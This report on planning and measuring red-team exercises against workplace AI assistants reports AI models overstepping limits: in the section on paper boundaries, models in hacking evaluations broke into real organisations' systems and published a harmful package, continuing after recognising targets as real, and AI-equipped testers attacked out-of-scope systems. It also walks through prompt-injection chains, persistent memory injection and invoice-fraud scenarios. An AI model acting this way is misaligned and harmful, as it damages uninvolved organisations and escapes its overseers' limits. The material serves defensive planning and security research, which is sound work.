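A company outside finance can combine the two approaches. NIST's template for rules of engagement is short enough to complete in a few meetings, and it covers exclusions, contacts and incidents well. It has no procedure for letting testers past a step they failed, so a company that wants to test a whole chain should take that part from the EU rules. Most companies will also have no test manager from the authority, so someone on the control team has to question overly generous leg-ups in the manager's place.

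### What an AI assistant adds to the scope

A company can test its own server without anyone else's permission, but testing an AI assistant may require permission from several other companies. The assistant usually runs on its vendor's systems, may use another developer's model, and can reach data held by further companies through connectors. NIST says that if part of a network belongs to someone else, the owner usually has to agree to the plan in writing. The ECB recommends that institutions include permission for testing in their contracts with suppliers. These clauses take time to negotiate, so a company should ask for them when it buys the assistant.

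Large cloud companies publish standing rules so that they do not have to approve every customer's test plan. Microsoft's Security Testing Rules of Engagement allow customers to test their own cloud services, but forbid access to other customers' data, denial-of-service tests and phishing of Microsoft's employees. These rules cannot authorise an attack on another company's service that Copilot reaches through a connector. For each connector, the control team has to either obtain the service owner's permission or exclude the connector. Researchers who have no contract with the owner rely on bug-bounty rules and legal protections.

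Searches through the assistant can expose employees' private information. A mailbox may contain messages about illness, pay or a dispute with a manager, and one broad question can bring up passages from many messages that the red team would never have opened by hand. NIST warns that testers may capture employees' personal data and data belonging to other organisations, and says the legal department should address privacy concerns before the test begins. The ECB's framework requires the red team to explain in its plan how it will protect people's privacy.

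The plan for an exercise that uses an assistant could list the topics testers may search for. A search on a permitted topic, such as supplier payments, may still turn up something private, so the rules should require testers to close such material without copying it. The assistant's chat history may keep the answer even after the testers delete their notes.

Planted text can also leave the company during ordinary work. An employee may forward the document to a customer, whose assistant then reads it. A red team can reduce this risk by keeping planted documents out of folders that guests can open. It can also give each text a unique marker so that the control team can search for copies. The text should contain only invented data and an instruction that would do no harm if a stranger's assistant followed it.

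Some changes last longer than the conversation that caused them, such as the instruction saved in ChatGPT's memory in the ZombAI demonstration. An intruder with access to a mailbox can leave rules that move or forward mail. Security software that scans for malware may miss both, because a memory entry is ordinary text and a mail rule is an ordinary setting. The red team should record each change as it is made. Afterwards, the control team should check the saved memories and mail rules, and ask the assistant a test question in a new conversation. The control team should repeat these checks if anyone restores the account from a backup.

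The vendor may replace the model during the test, as Microsoft did while Måløy was investigating the worm in Copilot for Word. In a 12-week exercise, a step that worked in week two may fail in week ten just because the model has changed. The testers should note the date of every attempt and, if the vendor reveals it, the model version.

Guides for testing AI agents deal with these hazards more directly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) has separate tests for an agent's permissions, its memory, its knowledge base and how damage spreads from one compromised agent. OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends in its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) that testers examine the model, the application built around it, the infrastructure and the behaviour of the whole system in use. Both guides help a company decide what to test, but the EU procedure gives more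 guidance on who approves each step of a live exercise and who can stop it.

### Test tenant or live system

A test tenant avoids many of these problems. It is a separate customer area in the cloud service, with its own accounts and, in this case, invented data. The red team can't read anyone's private mail there, a mistake won't corrupt real accounts, and the team can repeat an attack dozens of times.

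The invented data is also the main weakness. A tenant built for an exercise won't contain stray passwords like those Pen Test Partners found, or ten years of forgotten folders with the wrong permissions, unless someone reproduces them. It also has no employees doing their normal jobs, so the exercise can't test whether the finance team would phone the supplier or the defenders would notice a strange sign-in.

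Those are the reasons for testing live systems, which the EU rules require. The European Commission also insists on secrecy, because staff who expect a test will probably be more alert than usual. The ECB lets institutions add test systems to the scope if this does not weaken the test of critical functions.

A company can split the exercise between the tenant and the live system. In the tenant, the red team can develop its planted text, count how often the text works and confirm that it does nothing unexpected. The team can then use the same harmless text a few times on the live system, where the permissions and the defenders are real. The vendor's rules apply in both places, and the tenant also needs a verified barrier to the outside world.

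### When the boundary existed only on paper

On 30 July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The prompt stated that they had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

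Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached real organisations. In four of the six, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. When the model could not reach the simulated company, it found the real one and obtained several hundred rows from its database. In another run, a model published a harmful software package on a public registry as part of its attack on an invented company. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, including one at a security company.

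Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

These tests measured the models' capabilities rather than a company's defences, but any red team that uses an AI agent has the same problem with scope. The prompt set no limits on where the models could look. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in and out of scope, which is plausible but untested. In all four runs against the real company, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and the attack continued. In two of them, the model reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. A list of permitted systems would have contradicted that reasoning, but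 only a technical block would have stopped a model that ignored the list.

A newer research model did stop once its reasoning identified the target as real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison of models. A red team therefore shouldn't rely on its agent to stop at the boundary. Before the exercise, someone should try to connect to outside systems from every test machine and confirm that the attempt fails. Fictional companies should use domain names that the organisation has registered, or names ending in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet.

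Someone also needs to monitor the boundary while the test runs. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account. The two it had reached had not noticed the intrusions. A company planning a red-team exercise can name in advance the person who will contact any outsider the test affects.

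### A one-page scope for an invented firm

Quellmoor Supplies is an invented wholesaler with 300 employees and an AI assistant that searches its mail and shared files. Its directors worry most about invoice fraud. They do not want testers reading a real manager's mailbox, so the red team receives a new account and may not take over anyone else's. The exercise therefore will not show whether phishing could capture a manager's session, and the company has to test that separately.

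| Item | What Quellmoor and the red team agree |
|---|---|
| Loss and flag | The loss is a supplier payment to a criminal. The red team reaches its flag if finance staff change the bank details of an invented supplier. The new account belongs to Quellmoor, and the control team blocks any payment. |
| Adversary | A criminal who has stolen a sales employee's account and knows how the company pays its suppliers. |
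| Control team | The finance director, the head of IT and a deputy. Nobody else in finance or IT knows about the exercise. |
| Time | One week in a test tenant, then four weeks on the live system, on working days from 8:00 to 18:00. |
| Starting access | An account for an invented new member of the sales team, with that team's usual permissions and assistant. |
| Planned chain | Use the account's permission to search to learn who changes supplier details. Use its permission to edit a shared folder to place a document with false details there. See whether a finance employee's assistant repeats them and whether the employee acts on the answer. |
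| Fallback | Ask finance for the change by email from the sales account, using its permission to send mail. |
| Granted steps | After five working days, the control team may name the right finance employee. After ten, it may place the document in a finance folder. The red team reports both as granted. |
| In scope | Quellmoor's mail, shared files and assistant, within the vendor's testing rules, and the finance team's procedure for changing bank details. |
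| Out of scope | Payroll, personnel and legal files, real supplier records, other employees' accounts, customers, suppliers, private devices, and every connector whose owner has not agreed in writing. |
| Searches | Only about suppliers, payments and who approves them. Testers close any private material without copying it and tell the control team where they found it. |
| Planted text | Invented data, a harmless instruction and a unique marker. Only in folders without outside guests, and only after a trial in the test tenant. |
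| Stop at once if | Planted text reaches an outsider, a real supplier's record changes, private data leaves the company, the vendor objects, or anyone finds signs of a real intruder. |
| How to stop | Any member of the control team can stop the exercise by telephone. The red team confirms within 15 minutes and removes all planted text within an hour. Only the finance director can restart it, in writing. |
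| If an outsider is affected | The head of IT telephones them the same day. |
| Clean-up | On the last day, the red team removes its documents, mail rules and saved memories, and the control team closes the account and searches for the marker. It searches again after 30 days and after any restoration from a backup. |
| Test data | The red team keeps its records encrypted and deletes them once Quellmoor accepts the report. |

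## How is success measured, and how much of it is due to the AI?

If Quellmoor's red team reached its flag in the first week, the directors would know that the chain can work in their company, but not whether it would work one time in two or one time in 50. Staff might act differently on another day, and so might the assistant. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran injections that had succeeded in a public competition, and many failed against the same model.

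One successful run disproves a claim that an attack is impossible, but a company needs more runs, and more detail from each, to estimate a risk or compare two defences.

### What to record in each run

The red team can divide the attack chain into stages before the exercise starts. It then records when it reached each stage, what help it received and what the defenders did. This table shows such a record for Quellmoor, with invented results.

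| Stage | Reached after | Help from the control team | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn who changes supplier details | 40 minutes | None | Nothing |
| Place a document with false details in a shared folder | 1 working day | None | Nothing |
| A finance employee's assistant repeats the false details | 11 working days | Placed the document in a finance folder | The employee reported the answer to IT 3 hours later |
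| The employee changes the bank details | Not reached | None | IT removed the document 5 hours after the report |

The red team reached two stages alone and a third with help. Staff noticed the attack three hours after the assistant gave the false answer and removed the document after eight hours. They noticed it about ten working days after the team first placed the document, so a report has to state which event it measures detection time from.

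Defenders' times also depend on their tools. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent that helps analysts sort reported phishing emails. Analysts who had it found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those who didn't. Bono works for Microsoft, but the result is a good reason to record which tools the defenders had.

Researchers who test AI models as attackers already measure success by counting the stages a model completes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a simulated company network with 32 steps and an industrial one with seven. Models completed more steps when the researchers allowed them more computation, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Two results are therefore comparable only if the attackers had the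 same amount of time and computation.

Counting the weaknesses found instead of the attack stages completed can mislead. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent attack a test network on its own for eight hours. It found 22 valid weaknesses, against an average of 5.6 for human testers without AI, but never got past the outermost part of the network.

### What 20 runs can show

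Suppose a red team runs one step 20 times in a test tenant, clearing the assistant's chat and memory after each run, and succeeds three times, a rate of 15%. The true rate could be quite different, and a 95% confidence interval shows the plausible range. The Wilson interval suits small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.15 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 5% to 36%. The simpler textbook formula puts the lower end below zero. With 15 successes in 100 runs, the rate is still 15%, but the interval narrows to between 9% and 23%.

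An attacker may be able to try more than once. If tries are independent and each has a 15% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 0.80, or 80%.

The same calculation gives about 41% and 99% at the two ends of the interval. After 20 runs, the company would know little more than that a persistent attacker has a substantial chance of success.

Failing every time is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true success rate were 14%, a red team would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 20 failures can't rule out a rate near 14% at the usual 95% level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299 runs without a success. The Decoder describes a test of the AI model Claude Opus 5 in which attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios. By the same calculation, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%, assuming the scenarios resemble what attackers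 will actually try.

Attempts are often not independent. The next table compares published results with those expected if attempts were independent. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

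| Model | Success at one try | Number of tries | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

Repeated tries helped the attacker in every case, but by less than the formula predicts, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If a fifth of tasks had a 15.5% chance of success per try and the rest were immune, the average success rate would be 3.1% after one try and only about 18% after 15, close to the result for Sol. A red team should therefore report how many different tasks and attack texts it used and how often it tried each, because repeating one email twenty times shows how reliable that email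 is but little about how well another would work.

### Running the chain with and without the assistant

To find out what an assistant contributes, a company also needs to run the exercise without it, which Barracuda did not do. Comparable teams should get the same starting access, goal and time limit, and the company should choose at random which teams may use the assistant.

The measured benefit of an AI assistant depends on what the comparison teams may use instead. Yu and colleagues banned all language models in their comparison group. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) describes a trial of an AI agent for administrators in which all 162 participants could use other AI tools, so it measured what the agent added to tools people already had. An intruder can bring their own AI, so a company that wants to know whether its assistant makes a stolen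 mailbox more dangerous should allow other AI tools too. Adding a group limited to keyword search would show how much AI of any kind helps.

Learning between runs can distort the comparison. A team that has found a pending payment once will find it faster the second time, with or without the assistant. Using a new team for each run avoids this but adds differences in skill. Each team could instead do one run with the assistant and one without, in random order, in two tenants with different invented mail of similar difficulty. Staff learn too, and an employee who has fallen for one false request will probably look harder at the next.

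A method can look fast because people gave up early. In the administrators' trial, the researchers expected some participants without the agent to find a task too hard and stop, so they estimated how much longer the group without the agent would have needed to match the other group's accuracy. Averaging only the runs that reached the goal can also make a method look fast, because it leaves out the slowest runs. A fairer summary is the median time over all runs, counting each unfinished run as longer than the time limit.

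If the assistant makes a difference overall, the team can remove it from one step at a time to find out where. In Barracuda's chain, Copilot mapped the company, drafted two important messages and found the payment. Testing these four uses takes six versions of the chain: one with all four, four that each leave out a different use, and one with none. If a keyword search finds the payment almost as quickly, Copilot contributed little at that step. The four effects may not add up to the total. For example, a tester who already has Copilot's map of the company might write a convincing message without its help.

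Testing six versions 20 times each takes 120 runs and would still reveal only large differences. A team needs almost 100 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60%. Differences in time can take fewer runs to detect, because a time carries more information than a yes-or-no result. A team can repeat searches and drafts this often in a test tenant, but it can't ask a real finance department to approve 100 false requests.

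### Trials of attackers with and without AI

No published trial appears to have timed intruders in a stolen account with and without the victim's workplace assistant. The nearest evidence comes from trials in which the attackers had their own AI tool.

Yu and colleagues recruited 40 penetration testers, paired them mainly by experience, and randomly gave one tester in each pair access to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on a DeepSeek model. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical test network. All 40 got into its outermost part, but 13 of the 20 testers with AI found weaknesses on internal systems, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. The Wilson confidence intervals for those rates, 43% to 82% and 5% to 36%, do not overlap.

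That is strong evidence that the tool helped on this network, but weaker evidence that it would help on others, because 12 of those 13 testers got in through the same application. Two testers without AI got in through a gateway that nobody with AI managed to exploit, and the highest score also came from a tester without AI.

The testers with AI also broke the rules more often. Fifteen of them attacked systems outside the agreed scope, compared with two of the testers without AI, although four testers accounted for 87% of the 505 out-of-scope actions in the AI group. Independent experts rejected 25.5% of the findings that the AI group reported and about 19% of those from the group without AI. Relying on the testers' own reports would therefore have exaggerated the tool's benefit.

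*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier trial that found a much smaller effect from AI. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI models between September 2025 and January 2026. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than those without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models also refused at least one request from half of the AI group, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their abilities.

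A larger data set comes from NeuroGrid, a hacking competition in November 2025. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* calls it possibly the largest controlled comparison of its kind, with 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, the organiser's report, presents the data as a guide for security managers. But teams entered as either AI-assisted or human-only rather than being assigned at random. Teams that had already built an AI agent may also have been more skilled or motivated, so the AI-assisted teams' higher completion rate can't be credited to AI alone.

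### Competitions and benchmarks for prompt injection

There is far more evidence on prompt injection, since anyone can try an attack text in minutes. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a competition with 22 models and 44 forbidden behaviours. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the results, gives an average success rate of 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct ones, in which the attacker types to the model. When the researchers reran a selection of the attacks, they succeeded against most models on nearly every behaviour within ten tries.

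Dziemian and colleagues report on a later competition, limited to indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no hint of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

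Success rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Competitors could watch an attack fail and choose not to submit it for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. A red team can raise its reported success rate in the same way by leaving out abandoned drafts.

With so many attempts, the confidence intervals are very narrow. For agents that use tools, the rate was 4.82%, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That interval accounts only for chance variation. A few skilled competitors produced many of the successes, and a different group of people or scenarios could have produced a rate well outside it.

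The competition's conditions also favoured the attackers. They could see the conversation, they knew exactly which action they had to cause, and their text went straight into material the agent was reading. An attack like EchoLeak also has to get its text past filters and into what the assistant retrieves. The competition's success rates don't include those steps, so the same text would succeed less often in a full attack.

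Researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that others can repeat. *NetInjectBench* (2026) names AgentDojo and InjecAgent as influential benchmarks for agents with tools. It tests whether an agent that manages computer networks will carry out an action when the only "authorisation" comes from untrusted text. Scoring rules can differ even within one study. In the human competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attack in AgentDojo counted only if the agent also finished the user's own task. The study's automated attacks did not have to meet that condition, so the two success rates measure different things.

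An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%, even with safeguards on. A company therefore can't apply a vendor's figure for one product to another that uses the same model.

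### Why results expire when the model changes

Results can also become outdated after an exercise if the vendor changes the model. When Dziemian and colleagues ran the same set of successful attacks against two generations of Google's model, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Results from the older model would badly overstate the risk these attacks pose to the newer one.

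Updating a model does not always make it much harder to attack. In the figures that Schneier on Security quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 tries against 20.8% of targets with GPT-5.5 and 20.0% with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Luna, another GPT-5.6 variant, was 43.9%, so a vendor that switched an assistant from Sol to Luna could more than double the attackers' success rate. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on this benchmark, but that does not protect a company whose assistant runs on a different model.

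Attackers' tools also change, and the trial by Aguirre and colleagues was out of date within months as a guide to what novices can do. Almost nobody in that trial completed the harder attack chains, even with AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with models available in April 2026. It solved each in under an hour, with little human guidance and for less than $20 in total.

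A red team can keep its harmless test texts and rerun them whenever the vendor changes the model. This will catch a defence that has become worse, but it won't show that the new model is safe, because real attackers will write new texts for it. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues for this reason that security tests have to keep changing. A company therefore needs both old and new attacks in each round, and should report their success rates separately.

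### What audit logs let defenders see

An assistant's audit log can show when many of the steps in an exercise happened. If a company has auditing switched on, Microsoft records who used Copilot, when and in which application. The record lists the files and emails that Copilot opened to produce its answer, along with their sensitivity labels. It can also flag a suspected injection in one of those sources, and it includes the model's name and version.

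Sources differ on where defenders can read the question an employee asked Copilot. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says the audit log deliberately omits the text, so investigators have to retrieve it with a separate legal-search tool. Microsoft's description of the log also lists messages by identifier. But Microsoft says elsewhere that a viewer in Purview, its compliance software, can display prompts and responses, and a Microsoft blog lists prompt content among the data that reaches its threat-hunting tools. A company can check its own setup by asking Copilot a distinctive question and seeing which tools show the words.

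If an intruder uses a stolen account, the log records the questions under the employee's name, so defenders have to compare it with sign-in records to see that someone else was asking. If the attack uses an email with injected instructions, the log may show that Copilot opened a stranger's message while answering an unrelated question. The absence of an injection warning proves little, since EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's filter. A list of what Copilot read also doesn't show whether any of it left the company.

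After the exercise, the red team can compare its notes with these logs to check whether each step was recorded, whether the record raised an alert and whether a person acted on it. If a step wasn't recorded, the company needs better logging before more analysts can help, and if the record raised no alert, the company needs a new detection rule. Companies that use a non-Microsoft assistant should check that its conversations are being logged before the exercise starts, because Microsoft's audit system records them only if the customer has switched on separate billing, and it keeps them for 180 days.

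## What do bug bounties and legal protections allow?

Quellmoor's red team may deceive the finance department because Quellmoor's directors agreed to it in writing. An outside researcher who wants to try the same deception has no such agreement and can rely only on a published policy, usually the rules of a bug bounty.

A hired team can negotiate for a mailbox as its starting access and for permission to phish certain employees, and it can call the control team when it reaches something unexpected. A bounty researcher gets standard terms, which the company wrote without knowing what the researcher would find and can change at any time. Anthropic, for example, promises that vulnerabilities disclosed before a change stay under the older rules, but that doesn't clearly protect someone who is halfway through a test.

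### Rules written for one flaw at a time

Anthropic published its bounty rules on 7 May 2026. It closed its separate disclosure programme to new reports the same day and directed researchers to the bounty. Under the rules, each report should cover one vulnerability, unless the researcher needs to chain several to demonstrate their impact. Each report must include a working proof of concept, and Anthropic may close theoretical reports written by AI.

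The exception for chains conflicts with the rule that researchers may exploit a vulnerability only as far as they must to prove that it exists. If a flaw reveals an employee's password, signing in with it would show how serious the flaw is, but Anthropic forbids attacks that compromise anyone else's account. The researcher has to stop after finding the password and argue in writing for the rest of the chain. In a red-team exercise, testers usually take the first step so that they can take the next one.

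Researchers also may not intentionally read or use communications stored on Anthropic's systems, and they must report any accidental access. They may not download or keep anything they collect. Bounty researchers therefore have to prove a leak without keeping the leaked data, whereas a hired team can agree to keep encrypted records until the client accepts its report, as Quellmoor's does.

Some of Anthropic's exclusions affect only the reward, while others also put a researcher's legal protection at risk. Findings that involve an insider earn no reward. Phishing an employee also earns none, and it breaks the research guidelines that Anthropic uses to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic's promise not to sue depends on that decision.

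A researcher who needs to go further can ask first. Anthropic gives an address for questions about whether planned research fits its guidelines. A written answer that permits the next step, names the system and sets a limit would serve as brief rules of engagement.

### Barracuda's chain under Anthropic's rules

Barracuda presented its exercise as a controlled test, so the exercise did not depend on a bounty policy. If an outsider had tried the same steps on Anthropic's staff, each step would have broken at least one rule.

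| Step in Barracuda's chain | Anthropic's rule for outside researchers |
|---|---|
| Take over an employee's mailbox | No phishing of employees and no attacks that compromise other people's accounts |
| Hide from the defenders | Researchers must label their requests with their username on HackerOne, the platform that hosts the bounty |
| Ask the assistant about the company and its conversations | No deliberate access to stored communications |
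| Write to the chief executive as the employee | No social engineering |
| Take over the chief executive's session | No attacks that compromise other people's accounts |
| Find the pending transfer | No deliberate access to stored communications |
| Ask finance to change the bank details | No social engineering |
| Receive the payment | No illegal or harmful activity |

Starting from an assumed breach wouldn't help much. If an employee lent the researcher a mailbox, the finding would probably fall under the exclusion for insiders, and the later steps would still break the rules.

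The labelling rule helps a company tell researchers from criminals, but it also limits what a bounty can measure because it gives defenders a clue that no real attacker would supply.

Researchers can study an attack like EchoLeak under much easier conditions by using test accounts. In the November 2024 version of its Copilot bounty terms, Microsoft encouraged researchers to create a small number of test accounts or trial tenants to prove that data could cross from one to another. A researcher can send an email from one account, ask the assistant in the other an ordinary question, and see whether invented data comes back. This tests the attack without putting anyone else's mail at risk or deceiving an employee.

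Bounties therefore steer researchers towards what an outsider can make an assistant do and away from what an intruder can do with a stolen account. The small number of public reports on stolen accounts does not show that they are less dangerous. Companies that want to know about that danger have to commission the research themselves.

### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pay for

Google started a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the highest basic reward, $20,000, goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data in one of Google's flagship products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists Search, the Gemini apps, Gmail, Drive and Calendar among these products. Bonuses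 can raise the reward to $30,000. An attack that leaks sensitive data from the same products earns less, up to $15,000.

Some indirect prompt injections qualify for the programme, although SecurityWeek writes that prompt injections are outside it. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples. In one, planted text makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, it makes an assistant summarise someone's email and send the summary to the attacker.

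Google made the same distinction before the new programme began. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account, but rejected jailbreaks in the researcher's own session. Eligibility depends on who is affected. A user who persuades a model to write something offensive hasn't harmed anyone else's account, and Google wants such reports sent through the feedback tools in its products.

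These rewards are still a small part of Google's spending on outside research. SecurityWeek reports that Google had paid more than $430,000 in total for AI-related vulnerabilities by October 2025. In 2025 alone, Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers across all its programmes, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

Microsoft's 2024 bounty terms covered the consumer versions of Copilot and left related online services to its Microsoft 365 bounty. A top-quality report could earn $30,000 for a Critical flaw and $12,000 for an Important one. Data theft by injection can drop from Critical to Important if the victim has to click once, which could reduce the researcher's award by $18,000. This gives researchers a reason to keep looking for a zero-click version, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak.

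The same terms excluded injections whose effects only the attacker sees, and flaws in third-party software. In December 2025 Microsoft widened its bounties to cover critical flaws in other companies' code that directly affect its online services.

OpenAI (2026) introduced a bounty for safety problems in March, alongside its existing one for security. The new bounty covers attacks in which planted text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. To qualify, the attack must work at least 50% of the time.

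That threshold saves OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it suits multi-step attacks poorly. If an attack has three steps and each works three times in four, the whole attack succeeds 42% of the time (0.75³) and falls short. The attack with a 15% success rate in the last section's example would also fall short, though a persistent criminal could still use it. A bounty programme can reasonably set such a rule to limit its workload, but a company shouldn't use it to assess its own risk.

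OpenAI's announcement also gives no number of runs. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten tries, and one with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. A researcher near the threshold should report the total number of tries and successes.

| Programme | Qualifying problems | Excluded problems | Rule that matters most for a chain |
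|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks and other problems with a model's answers | Stop at the minimum proof |
| SecurityWeek on Google, October 2025 | Harm to a victim's account or data | Jailbreaks | Rewards depend on the final effect |
| Microsoft, November 2024 | Critical and Important flaws in Copilot | Effects that only the attacker sees | Use only your own accounts and data |
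| OpenAI, March 2026 | Hijacked agents and other safety problems | Jailbreaks | The attack must work half the time |

Companies that exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties may still want to hear about them. OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms. Anthropic has an email address for reporting jailbreaks, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts researchers by application and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A researcher who joins works more like a hired tester but gives up some freedom to publish.

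### How Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems

In a dispute in October 2026, Anthropic and a security startup called Cathedral read such rules very differently. The Washington Post broke the story on 26 October after reviewing a draft of Cathedral's report. The fullest retelling is *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

Cathedral ran AI agents against Anthropic under the bounty. According to Anthropic, the researchers spent several days trying to break into the company's own software and failed. They then turned to software that other companies had supplied to Anthropic for administration and sales. Cathedral says its agents found a way in within 12 hours.

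Both statements can be true if Cathedral counted only the time its agents needed for the successful route. In that case, the total time Anthropic resisted the attack would also include the failed days. Neither side has published a timeline that would show whether Cathedral counted this way.

The agents reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and Slack chat messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic said that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which also held basic user account records and business contacts for some customers and partners. It said the researchers had not reached customers' messages to its models, the models' answers, its AI systems' code or the model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make a model work).

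In this case, AI agents were the attackers, and they reached further data through ordinary business software connected to Anthropic's systems. They did not go through a workplace assistant, so the case adds nothing to the evidence on Copilot or similar tools. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, notes that nobody has named the suppliers or the vulnerabilities. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which permissions the software held or whether the agents needed more than one flaw.

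*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, via the Post, as saying, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us." Anthropic cut off the access the same day. It informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

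The word "some" means that Anthropic does not claim to have caught everything. Anthropic also doesn't say how long the agents had been inside before the first alert. The defence worked fairly well if the alert came within minutes, but if it came after the agents had read the Slack messages, a spy would already have had the messages.

Anthropic complained that Cathedral had not fully followed the bounty's rules, had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems, and had overstated the findings' significance for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good security research practice. In its draft, Cathedral calls the findings a wake-up call for American companies because weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger even the most advanced organisations.

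Cathedral and Anthropic may define "minimum" differently. The bounty rules tell researchers to avoid the content of communications unless they come across it by accident. Cathedral reported that Slack messages discussed advanced models, so someone there or one of its agents must have seen at least part of a message or the name of a channel. That could have been accidental, or a short look could have been the only way to show what the flaw exposed. Cathedral's records of what its agents opened would be much better evidence than either company's statement.

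Both sides are partly right about the size of the danger. Anthropic's most valuable secrets stayed out of reach, so the case does not show that a rival could have stolen a model this way. But the business systems held the kind of information that helps attackers choose their next target, as similar information did for the criminals who robbed Binance.

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the coding company Cognition, read the report at the Post's invitation. Stamos said the researchers had found significant problems, and that everyone finds it hard to manage the risk from outside applications connected to a company's systems. Stamos also thought Anthropic had managed its software suppliers poorly and could have done better. These comments support Cathedral's technical finding but do not settle whether the researchers followed the rules.

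Both companies had reasons to present the case in their own way. Cathedral, founded by former members of the government's cost-cutting office DOGE, sells AI security tools to the US government and businesses. Three federal agencies had recently hired it for security work, 凤凰网 reports, and investors valued it at $1.4 billion. Anthropic was in conflict with the government because the Pentagon had barred it from federal systems earlier that year. It also had an interest in making the intrusion look small.

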